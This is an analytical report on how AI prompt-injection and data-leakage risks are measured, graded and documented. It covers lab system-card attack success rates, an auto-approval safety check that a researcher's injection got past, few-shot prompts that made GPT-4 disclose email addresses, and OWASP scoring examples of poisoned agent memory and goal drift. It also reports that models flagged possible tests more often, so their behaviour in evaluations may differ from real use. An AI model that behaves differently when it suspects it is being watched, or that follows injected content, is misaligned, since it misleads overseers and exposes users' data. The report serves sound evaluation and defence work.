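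The MLCommons benchmark's records are more useful to an auditor than its headline number because they include the datasets, configurations, logs and judge version needed to check each run. MLCommons does not publish the attacks, which makes it harder for developers to tune their systems to the test. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 it still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

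### Comparing the laboratories' figures

System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, now include many prompt-injection results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the same outside benchmark, from Gray Swan. The Claude Opus 5 figures below come from press reports of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's card.

| Card | Model | Test | Result |
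|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% succeed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 20.0% succeed |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts | 8.5% succeed |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 27.0% succeed |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect injections, per query | 99.79% resisted |

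Opus 5's score of 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as secure. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, scoring 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. The change of test changed its score by seven points, more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, so Astra's score reflects those safeguards as well as the model.

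Sol was tested on both sets of attacks, so it offers a rough common reference. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the other. This is some evidence in favour of Opus 5, but the extra attacks in OpenAI's set might have been harder for Opus 5 than for Sol. Settling the comparison would require testing Opus 5 and Astra on the same attacks with the same safeguards.

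A score based on few scenarios can also change considerably when one is added. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 1,130 attacks cover 28 scenarios. If each scenario has equal weight, adding one in which the attack always works would raise Opus 5's score from 2.0% to about 5.4%. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests but not for the 8.5% and 27.0%.

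OpenAI's internal figure is even less comparable. It measures the share of attacks resisted rather than the share that succeed, and it is an average per query rather than the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. A score of 99.79% means that the model failed to resist attacks in 0.21% of queries, down from 3.77% for Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

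The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's product safeguards on. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%, higher than the 0.93% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The zero result therefore applies only to the product with its safeguards, and a company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 without them can't rely on it. Even for the product, the exact 95% confidence interval for zero successes in 129 independent scenarios extends to about 2.8%.

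The cards have improved in some ways. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* noted that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reported tests of only one kind of access, using attacks OpenAI already knew. The Gray Swan results in the Astra card cover coding, tool use and computer use. They also show real progress within each laboratory, since the older and newer models faced the same attacks. Anthropic has released two further generations since Opus 5, and in September it described one of them, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust model yet on the outside benchmark.

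### Coverage and independence

A test result depends on which attacks the testers thought of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes attacks on Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

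Both results can be correct. With no successes in 720 independent attempts, the exact 95% interval for the success rate extends to only 0.5%. If the ten runs of each scenario always have the same outcome, there are effectively only 72 independent attempts, and the upper limit is 5%. Neither limit covers attacks unlike those in the 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's was evidently such an attack.

Adding more attacks helps only if they differ in kind. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that agents trained on a larger collection of injections became easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be one attack repeated. A developer that reports thousands of attacks should therefore state how many distinct kinds they represent.

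Who wrote the attacks also matters. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks and then uses GPT-Red to measure their resistance to injection. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, so this is a demanding test. But a model may learn to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular, and outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

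Models may also detect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent that behaves more cautiously in apparent tests could have a lower attack success rate in evaluations than in real use.

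Outside testers can remove some of these doubts, though they have their own interests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, includes data theft as an attacker goal and uses fixed rules to score success. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company also sells security services, so it benefits when models look vulnerable, while developers have an interest in their models looking safe.

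*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, based on tests under identical conditions. Unlike a success rate per attempt, this cost takes account of repeated attempts. The leaderboard covers help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but testers could use the same design for data leaks by planting invented customer records and estimating the cost of extracting one.

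## How does a measured leakage rate become a grade or a pass?

A chatbot that leaks data in 3% of attacks might be acceptable if it only has access to customers' shoe sizes, but not if it has access to their HIV results. To turn the 3% into a verdict, an auditor needs a rule, and someone has to choose the numbers in it. The rule can be a single pass mark or a set of severity bands, which assign ranges of metric values to levels of seriousness.

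The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes a leakage metric with no such rule. It counts the items of information that a system has disclosed, such as the number of users whose data got out. The entry warns that the count doesn't show how severe a leak is, because it ignores how sensitive the items are. A hundred leaked postcodes and a hundred leaked diagnoses both score 100. So do 100 leaks in 200 attempts and 100 leaks in ten million. The count could tell a company how many people to notify after a breach, but it couldn't tell a buyer whether to trust the product. (The OECD doesn't vet or endorse the metrics in its catalogue.)

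### From 84% to a grade of E

Galdon Clavell and colleagues work through one risk, leakage of personal data, from framework to grade. They match it to entries in seven outside frameworks. They class four matches as exact: AIUC-1 (a certification standard for AI agents), the MIT AI Risk Repository, AIR 2024 and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. NIST's generative AI profile and the W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary are close matches, and the EU AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks is a narrow one. One test can therefore provide evidence relevant to all seven. But the firm sets its own bands for converting the result into a grade, so a bad grade doesn't show that a model breaks the AI Act.

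The test covers personal data in the model's context. The tester supplies email addresses and measures the disclosure rate, the share of trials in which an address appears in the output. The test has three versions, each putting more pressure on the model than the last. The results are for GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023.

| What the prompt adds | Disclosure rate | Severity (0 to 5) |
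|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1 |
| One example of the model disclosing personal data | 51% | 4 |
| Three such examples | 84% | 5 |

On the severity scale, a leakage rate of 0% is of little or no concern, while 51% means the model fails most of the time. The top band starts at 60%, where Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider the model effectively unprotected. The grade, from A to E, depends on the highest severity in any test, so a single 5 results in an E. The auditor also records whether the problem is isolated or widespread. Here the label is "SYSTEMIC" because two of the three tests reached severity 3 or above.

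The mean disclosure rate of 45% doesn't show the most useful finding, which is that the model refused every plain request but complied about half the time after a single example. The mean also depends on the mix of tests. Adding seven tests with a result of 0% would lower it to 13.5% without any change to the model, while the worst result would still be 84%. The firm calculates a separate rate for each type of personal data because a model with a good average could still readily give out phone numbers.

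When the grade is based on the worst result, more testing tends to produce a worse grade. Suppose a model recites memorised data in 20% of attempts, whatever the prompt. In one test of 50 attempts, the measured rate has a 6% chance of reaching 30% by luck. If the auditor runs 20 such tests, the chance that at least one reaches 30% is about 71%. An auditor who tests too little may instead give too good a grade. Someone who had made only the plain request to GPT-4 would have recorded a severity of 1. The grade therefore means little without a list of the tests used to produce it.

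### Why memorised data has a stricter band

For memorised training data, the top band starts at 30% instead of 60%, because the people affected don't know about the exposure, unlike people who type their details into a chat.

That argument supports a stricter band for memorised data, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 30% rather than 10%. It also fits some data in context poorly. The online shop's support chatbot reads addresses from order records that the shop supplied, and a customer whose address leaks to a stranger may never have used the chatbot. The firm lists leakage between customers as a separate form of this risk but hasn't yet attached a test to it, so the published bands don't directly cover the shop's main concern.

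The choice of denominator can matter as much as the band. In the earlier example, the same log gave a leakage rate of 3% by attempt and 30% by customer. If the leaked details had been memorised, the 30% rate would fall in the highest severity band and the 3% rate far below it.

The bands also have an exception for regulated settings, where a single leak of identifying data "may warrant elevated severity regardless of rate". This is sensible for an HIV clinic, where one leak can ruin someone's life, but it brings back some of the judgement the bands were meant to replace. Two auditors could apply the same bands to the same log and still disagree about whether the exception applies.

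The example is better evidence that the procedure can be carried out than that its grades are right. The disclosure rates come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark from 2023, and were measured on a model that is now very old. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the bands a first calibration that they expect to refine. They published this example in full but keep most of their other thresholds private, so outsiders can recalculate this E but not most of the firm's other grades.

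### Grading from project files

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, grade AI projects without attacking them. Their method uses the techniques and mitigations in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue:

1. An assessor looks in specified project files for evidence of each control and scores it from 0 to 3. For example, a project with no rate limit scores 0, a fixed limit scores 1, a separate limit for each customer organisation scores 2 and a limit that adapts to use scores 3.
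2. Software combines the control scores into a strength for each mitigation. Some controls are mandatory and others are alternatives to one another. The strength is the lower of the weakest mandatory score and the best alternative score.
3. Software gives each attack technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 means the attack is easiest. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, the technique gets a 3.

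The rules always turn the same assessor's scores into the same levels. Huang and colleagues ran 302 automated proof checks on the rules, and all passed. The checks showed, for example, that every combination of scores produces a level and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. They show that the rules are consistent, but not that an attack with a feasibility level of 0 would fail in practice, because nobody carries out the attack. A request limit for each customer organisation scores 2 whether it allows ten requests a minute or ten thousand.

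Human judgement still affects the first step. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two projects and agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores. Eleven of the 12 disagreements were by a single level, and Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have little effect overall. But in seven of the 12, one assessor found some evidence of a control and the other found none. These disagreements matter more than the others because a missing control can put a technique at the worst level.

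The full method has 62 controls, but only 15 could be scored from public files. The trial used those 15 to assess 54 techniques in five open-source projects. Missing evidence counted as a missing control, which may make the projects look weaker than they are. Huang and colleagues then recalculated the results as if eight controls had the top score wherever they applied. A combined index of the attack levels fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one technique at the worst level. A grade based only on the worst result would not have shown this improvement.

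The results also depend on which controls the policy treats as mandatory. When a stricter version made every control linked to a mitigation mandatory, all 54 techniques got the worst level in all five projects, before and after the improvements. Such a rule is perfectly repeatable, but it can't show which projects are more careful.

### OWASP's vulnerability scores

OWASP is developing a scoring system called AIVSS for vulnerabilities in AI agents. Version 0.8 starts with a score from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, and raises it to reflect what the agent can do. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. The formula is:

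AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor total / 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if protection is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database of a public relations agent, which then leaks internal company data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, the factors total 7.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97. The increase is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, which brings the score to 8.9 if protection is weak. The agent's abilities therefore move the flaw from Medium (4.0 to 6.9) to High (7.0 to 8.9) on the CVSS severity scale, where Critical starts at 9.0.

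This can help an owner decide what to fix. In another example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals, and a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because repairing the original flaw would do little to reduce the risk.

The formula has no input for a measured leakage rate, however. An agent that leaks in 1 out of 1,000 attacks could get the same score as one that leaks in 900, unless the assessor accounts for the difference in one of the ratings. The mitigation factor would be the most natural place, since "strong" protection has to be validated and work consistently under real conditions. But OWASP doesn't specify what leakage rate counts as strong.

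That judgement can decide the band. With strong protection, even a score of 10 falls to 6.7, so no flaw can be rated High or Critical. The leaking public relations agent's score would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as a provisional value, chosen by consensus, and plans to adjust it as organisations report data.

The bands may also separate risks less well than the CVSS scores they start from. Three of OWASP's ten worked examples are Critical under CVSS, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. After the adjustment for agents, seven are Critical and three are High. High scores are expected because these examples all concern serious risks with weak protection, but the bands would give a company with ten such findings less help in deciding which to fix first.

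OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores. The scores rank flaws, but going from 5 to 6 may not add as much harm as going from 9 to 10. For the same reason, OWASP advises treating two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. The same caution applies to the formula, which adds ten rough ratings as though half a point for memory were exactly equal to half a point for autonomy.

### What a clean result supports

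A test that finds no leaks might seem to need no grading rule. But its meaning depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true leakage rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a shortcut to a one-sided bound, which here is 1%. The two-sided 95% interval in the shop's rewritten requirement is more cautious and would extend to 1.2%.

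| Attempts with no leaks | 95% upper bound | Leaks per million queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | About 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

For a service that handles a million queries a day, 300 clean attempts are therefore consistent with nearly 10,000 leaks a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, because the bound is an upper limit. But even a true rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 leaks a day, and 300 attempts would produce no leaks 74% of the time.

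These daily figures assume that real queries are as likely to cause a leak as the tester's attempts. If the tester's attempts were all attacks but only one real query in 1,000 is an attack, the same bound allows about ten leaks a day from attacks.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent and that no attack is better than the tester's. If the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 records, and all ten tries at a record always had the same outcome, the bound would rise to 9.5%.

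### A precedent from cryptographic hardware

Makers of cryptographic chips have faced a similar problem for years. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, and an attacker who measures these variations can sometimes work out its secret key. Testing laboratories traditionally tried the best known attacks, but the list kept growing. In 2011, researchers at the company Cryptography Research proposed a general test for leakage that doesn't require the laboratory to recover the key:

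1. The laboratory records the chip's power consumption many times while it encrypts one fixed text, and many more times while it encrypts random texts with the same key. Each recording, called a trace, contains measurements at many points in time.
2. At each point, the laboratory divides the difference between the two groups' average power by the standard error of that difference. The result is called t.
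3. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the power consumption probably depends on the data. A chip with no leak would cross that threshold at a given point only about once in 100,000 tests.
4. The laboratory repeats the test on new traces. The chip fails if both tests find a difference at the same point and in the same direction.

The international standard ISO/IEC 17825, published in 2016, made this approach its only required test for one important class of power attacks on symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, found that the standard kept the test but allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each point, which lowered the threshold for t from 4.5 to about 2.

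That makes false alarms very likely on long traces. Even with the repeat test, the chance of at least one matching false alarm exceeds 50% once a trace has 600 points. By the same formula, a chip with no leaks would fail about 83% of the time on a trace of 1,400 points, if the points are independent. With the original threshold, the chance stays close to zero even for traces with millions of points. An AI standard with many separate leakage tests could have the same problem. A sound system with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

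A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real leaks easier to miss. Whitnall and Oswald recovered keys from differences as small as about 0.04 standard deviations on the chips they studied. Detecting a difference of that size in a single test, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, takes about 32,500 traces. The standard specified 10,000 traces for its third security level and 100,000 for its fourth. A chip that leaks at many points gives the laboratory more chances to detect a leak, so the fourth level was adequate in Whitnall and Oswald's example. But they also argue that evaluators should care about differences as small as 0.001 standard deviations, which would take nearly 52 million traces to detect. Other researchers have used up to 500 million traces to attack protected chips.

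Even with more traces, the required test could still miss leaks, because it uses one fixed key and looks only for differences in average power. Some protected chips leak in ways that don't change the average. Whitnall and Oswald stress that failing to find a leak doesn't prove there is none. Their criticism concerns the 2016 edition, which ISO/IEC (2024) has replaced.

### What a fixed pass mark gains and hides

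A fixed pass mark, as in the shop's rewritten requirement, lets people dispute the limit before they know who will pass. It also gives suppliers a target and buyers a figure to put in a contract. The chip standard shows why the mark has to come with a sample size and a list of tests. A t of 4.5 is weaker evidence of leakage when it appears somewhere in a trace with a million points than when it comes from a single measurement.

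The rule also determines who benefits from weak testing. Under the chip standard, a product passes unless the laboratory finds significant evidence of a leak, so a laboratory that collects too few traces will tend to pass leaky chips. The shop's chatbot, by contrast, passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 1%. Even 300 attempts without a leak would not be enough; the shop would need at least 368. AI leakage standards should generally use the second kind of rule because it gives companies a reason to test more. The drawback is cost, especially for a small company with a safe product but a limited testing budget.

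Any fixed boundary also exaggerates small differences. Under Galdon Clavell and colleagues' bands, 59 disclosures in 100 trials get a severity of 4 and 61 get a 5. The exact 95% confidence interval for 60 disclosures in 100 runs from about 50% to 70%, so the two results are practically the same. Someone who sees only the severities would think the model with 61 disclosures was clearly worse. They would also miss the difference between 61% and 99%, which are both in the top band.

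A pass mark set as a rate also does not account for how often people use the product. A 1% limit allows one leak for a shop that faces 100 attacks a year, but 10,000 for a service that faces a million. A standard could instead limit the expected number of leaks per year and have each operator work out the corresponding rate. Operators would then have to estimate how many attacks they face, which is hard and easy to understate. A regulator could reduce that problem by setting a few volume classes, with a stricter rate for each larger class.

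## What do model cards and system cards say about security?

A pass mark helps a buyer only if somebody publishes a result to compare with it. A buyer would probably look first in the model card, a short structured document describing a model's use, performance and limits. The largest models often also have a much longer system card. Model cards rarely contain security results. System cards contain many, but the form of these results varies between laboratories and releases.

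### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is and how it works.
2. Intended use: what the model is for, and what it isn't for.
3. Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect its performance.
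4. Metrics: which measures the developer chose, and why.
5. Evaluation data: what the developer tested it on.
6. Training data: the same details if possible, or at least a minimum.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by the chosen factors.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know.

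None of the nine sections of a model card is about security. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed the format because commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on groups such as darker-skinned women, and this came to light only after the systems were in use. A developer could mention attacks under ethical considerations, but the format doesn't require it.

The format would suit leakage results quite well, though. Its main idea is to break results down by group so that a good average can't hide a bad result. In the paper's example card, for a model that detects smiles, a much larger share of the "smiling" verdicts were wrong for older men than for other groups. A card for the online shop's support chatbot could similarly break leakage down by attacker, with separate rates for a curious customer and a fraudster with a script.

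The metrics section includes a model's "decision thresholds", such as the score above which the smile detector reports a smile. These aren't pass marks, and a developer can complete all nine sections without saying what error rate would be too high.

Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and recommended using them alongside other tools, including third-party audits and adversarial testing.

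*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for data. Its questions cover motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several bear on leakage: whether the dataset contains confidential material, whether a reader could identify individuals from it, and whether people who consented to its use can later withdraw consent. An auditor could use the answers to choose which records to try to extract from a model, but not to determine whether the model leaks them. Gebru and colleagues also state that a datasheet isn't meant as proof of what a dataset contains.

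### What developers fill in

Many developers leave most of the card empty, and many models have no card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models there had a card, or about 43%. (The paper gives 44.2%, which doesn't match its counts.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

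The researchers looked for seven standard sections, none of them on security. The training section was the most common, appearing in 74.3% of cards, while 17.4% had a section on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Cards for the 100 most popular models more often had sections on evaluation (47%) and limitations (39%).

These figures are out of date, but how the environmental sections were produced is still relevant to anyone who wants to add a security section. About 85% of them came from tools that built the model and wrote part of the card automatically. Software can therefore fill in a field that most people neglect, if it already has the information.

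A completed section may still contain little information about the model. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% discussed risks. Of those, 96% used wording copied from a set of 2,672 cards. Original text on risks therefore appeared in well under 1% of all cards.

### Mentions of security and evidence of it

More recent figures appear better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, all of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the 500, 498 had a model card, and 288 of those cards mentioned information security.

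The researchers counted a card as mentioning a topic if it contained any word on a list. The list for information security includes "malware" and "phishing", but also "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity". A card therefore counts as mentioning information security if its developer praises the model's "reasoning capabilities" or writes that security was not tested.

The keyword lists for information security and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks both include every word beginning with "capabilit". Any card containing "capabilities" should therefore appear in both totals. Since 256 cards matched the second list, that one word could account for as many as 256 of the 288 cards counted as mentioning information security. The method can also miss relevant cards, because "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" aren't on the information security list, but it seems much more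 likely to overstate disclosure than to understate it.

Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough the cards were (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered much more, and cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more of the listed words than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. This is compatible with the older finding that popular models have fuller cards, because Chae and colleagues compared only models that were already very popular. They measured thoroughness by counting words from the same lists, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the documentation. It does suggest that developers can't count on getting more downloads by writing more about safety.

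Chae and colleagues' more serious complaint is that the cards contain "non-operational safety claims", typically warnings such as that a model "may generate harmful content". No test could show this to be false, and it applies equally to a model that does so once in a million replies and one that does so in every other reply. To make such a claim operational, the developer would have to state how it tested the model, which failures it saw and which kinds of attack weakened the safeguards. In the shop's case, "may reveal personal data" would become "revealed another customer's address in 3 of 1,000 scripted conversations", which someone else can check.

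Their own template for a safety card goes some way towards this. It has fields for the jailbreak test set, the success rate and the most effective type of attack. Fields elsewhere in the template record the size of a test, its date and who or what judged the answers. For leaks of the system prompt, the developer ticks "Resistant", "Vulnerable" or "Not tested". The third box is an improvement because an empty section doesn't show whether a developer found nothing or never looked. But the template doesn't define "Resistant", so two developers with the same leakage rate could tick different boxes. For leaks of training data, the nearest field is a tick box labelled "Privacy & data protection".

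Reading the cards gives a less favourable result than counting words. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 AI ethics guidelines with ten model cards. Sixteen of the guidelines call for an explanation of security measures against outside threats, but none of the cards gives one. One card reports on an audit, and none mentions a certificate of compliance.

Ten cards is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all cards explained their security measures, a random ten would include none that did about 6% of the time. But the researchers took five of the ten from cards that earlier studies had praised, which makes the result stronger evidence. The result is also hard to reconcile with the keyword count. If 288 out of 500 cards explained their security measures, the chance of randomly drawing ten that didn't would be about 1 in 5,000. The two studies used different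 samples from different years, but the most likely explanation is that most of the 288 cards only mention a security keyword.

### A tenth section for security

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes adding a tenth section to the model card, with five headings. The table compares these headings with the audit chain, which runs from a stated requirement to evidence that someone else can check.

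| Heading | What the developer should state | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | How sensitive the data is, how many people have access and of what kind, and what an attacker could gain | The attacker's skill, budget and number of attempts |
| Training and evaluation data | Where the data came from, and whether the developer cleaned it or trained the model to resist attacks | How much of the data the model reveals |
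| Model security | Which defences the developer applied to the model and how, and whether it carries a watermark | Results with and without the defences |
| Stealing and inference attack mitigations | How many queries a user can make in a given time, and whether the operator analyses user behaviour, checks log-ins and stores data securely | The leakage rate at that number of queries |
| Security testing | Whether anyone has tested the model's security, for instance by trying to break in, and the results | Who ran which attacks, the metric, the pass mark and the logs |

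The risk analysis provides a good part of a threat model, which most model cards lack altogether. An auditor can also use the query limit to see how many attempts an attacker can make.

Otherwise, the section mostly records what the developer did. The shop could complete it truthfully by writing that its chatbot handles customer addresses, that its supplier cleaned the training data and pruned the model, that customers must log in and can send 60 messages a minute, and that a security firm tested the chatbot in March and found nothing critical. All five headings would have an answer, but a reader couldn't tell whether the chatbot leaks in one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. Appel doesn't specify a metric or a pass mark, or say who should check the answers.

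The headings also fit older kinds of AI system better than chatbots. Appel's list of the most common attacks includes stealing the model and membership inference, but not prompt injection. None of the headings covers material in the model's context, so the shop's main worry, that one customer will see another's address, would come up only if the security testers happened to look for it.

For datasheets, Appel adds four questions:

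- Does the dataset's purpose put it at greater risk of attack?
- Did its creators take measures against attacks when they processed the data?
- Is there a list of known successful attacks on the dataset and malicious access to it?
- Will there be security updates?

The third question would probably help buyers most, since it is about events rather than intentions. But an answer of "no" could mean either that there have been no known attacks or that nobody keeps a list. It would be better to ask for the list itself and, if it is empty, who looked for attacks and when.

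Some developers may also not know the answers. Appel cites interviews in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks the interviewers named. Such people could find out the answers when given a form, or they could fill it in wrongly. Appel acknowledges this problem, and also that developers who leave the existing sections empty will probably leave a new one empty too.

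Appel also does not test whether a security section makes systems safer, but suggests an experiment. An organisation would require some of its staff to use the new section, then run the same attacks on systems documented with and without it and compare the success rates. It could also compare how much security information the two sets of documents contain. For a fair result, the organisation would have to choose the staff at random, since careful teams might otherwise volunteer. It would also need many systems in each group, because a thousand attacks on one system reveal little about other systems. The attackers should be able to read the documents, in case these help them.

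### What system cards add

System cards report measured security outcomes, which model cards lack. Anthropic and OpenAI both use them to publish attack success rates for prompt injection, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also reports how often agents sent data where they shouldn't have. Both companies include at least some of the test conditions.

Much of the other security material covers how dangerous the model could be to other people's systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. A cybersecurity rating of this kind doesn't measure how well the model itself resists attack, though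 a reader could easily think it does.

The two subjects are connected because a model that can break into other systems is more tempting to steal. OpenAI responded to the rating with stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring. These controls are sensible, but a list of them is process evidence and doesn't show whether they would stop a criminal gang or only an amateur. RAND's five security levels are meant to convey that information.

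Anthropic's recent cards each cover two products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A security result therefore means little without the name of the configuration tested. Two days after publishing the June card for the previous pair, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had said "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The same mistake in a table of attack results could make a product appear to have safeguards it lacks.

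Training data is the largest disclosure gap for anyone measuring leakage. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and methods for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without the data and methods, an outsider cannot run the standard extraction test or LiRA.

### Whether the same fields return

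Cards from the same laboratory tend to cover the same topics. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong found the June card for *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* very similar to the cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and skipped the parts that had changed little. The card was 319 pages long, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had one or two pages in mind. In a card that long, a buyer needs to know where to find a given result and whether it means the same as it did in the previous card.

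The test under a heading can change from one card to the next, as OpenAI's prompt-injection tests did between GPT-5.5 and Astra. The name of a metric can also mislead. In April, Anthropic had to revise the wording of its Mythos Preview card to distinguish its internal version of a capability index from the public one.

Comparisons between laboratories are harder still, partly because each laboratory tends to compare a new model with its own previous one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison can help a company decide whether to upgrade from Sol, but not whether to choose Astra or Claude.

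The cards do have a dated change log, which an auditor would welcome. Most of the published entries correct or clarify the document. The four entries for Mythos Preview fix typing errors, remove a quotation that came from another model, revise the name of the capability index and update an outside group's findings. The log for the Astra card is more substantial. In September, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to a security test with no successful attacks. But neither log records which security flaws the laboratory has found and fixed in the product.

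### A card that records hazards and fixes

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), who work at the software company Red Hat, propose making that record part of the card in *Blueprints of Trust*. They found that existing system cards differed in their sections, metrics and risk categories, and that most were PDFs or web pages that software couldn't easily compare. The cards also concentrated on the model and left out much of what surrounds it, such as stored conversations, document databases, access rights and rate limits. In the shop's case, the chatbot might leak an address because the database gave it another customer's order, which testing the model alone wouldn't reveal.

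Their proposed Hazard-Aware System Card has three essential parts:

- A blueprint of the system, with its components, data flows, model versions, data sources and intended use.
- An analysis of hazards, with a log of possible harms, the probability of each and the safeguards against it.
- A list of the security flaws and safety hazards that the developer has fixed in the current version.

Security flaws in ordinary software already have public identifiers, called CVE numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a similar label for AI safety hazards, such as ASH-2025-0023, so that a buyer can ask two suppliers about the same problem. Until a central body exists to issue the labels, each developer would assign its own. They admit that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion, which would make the labels much less useful.

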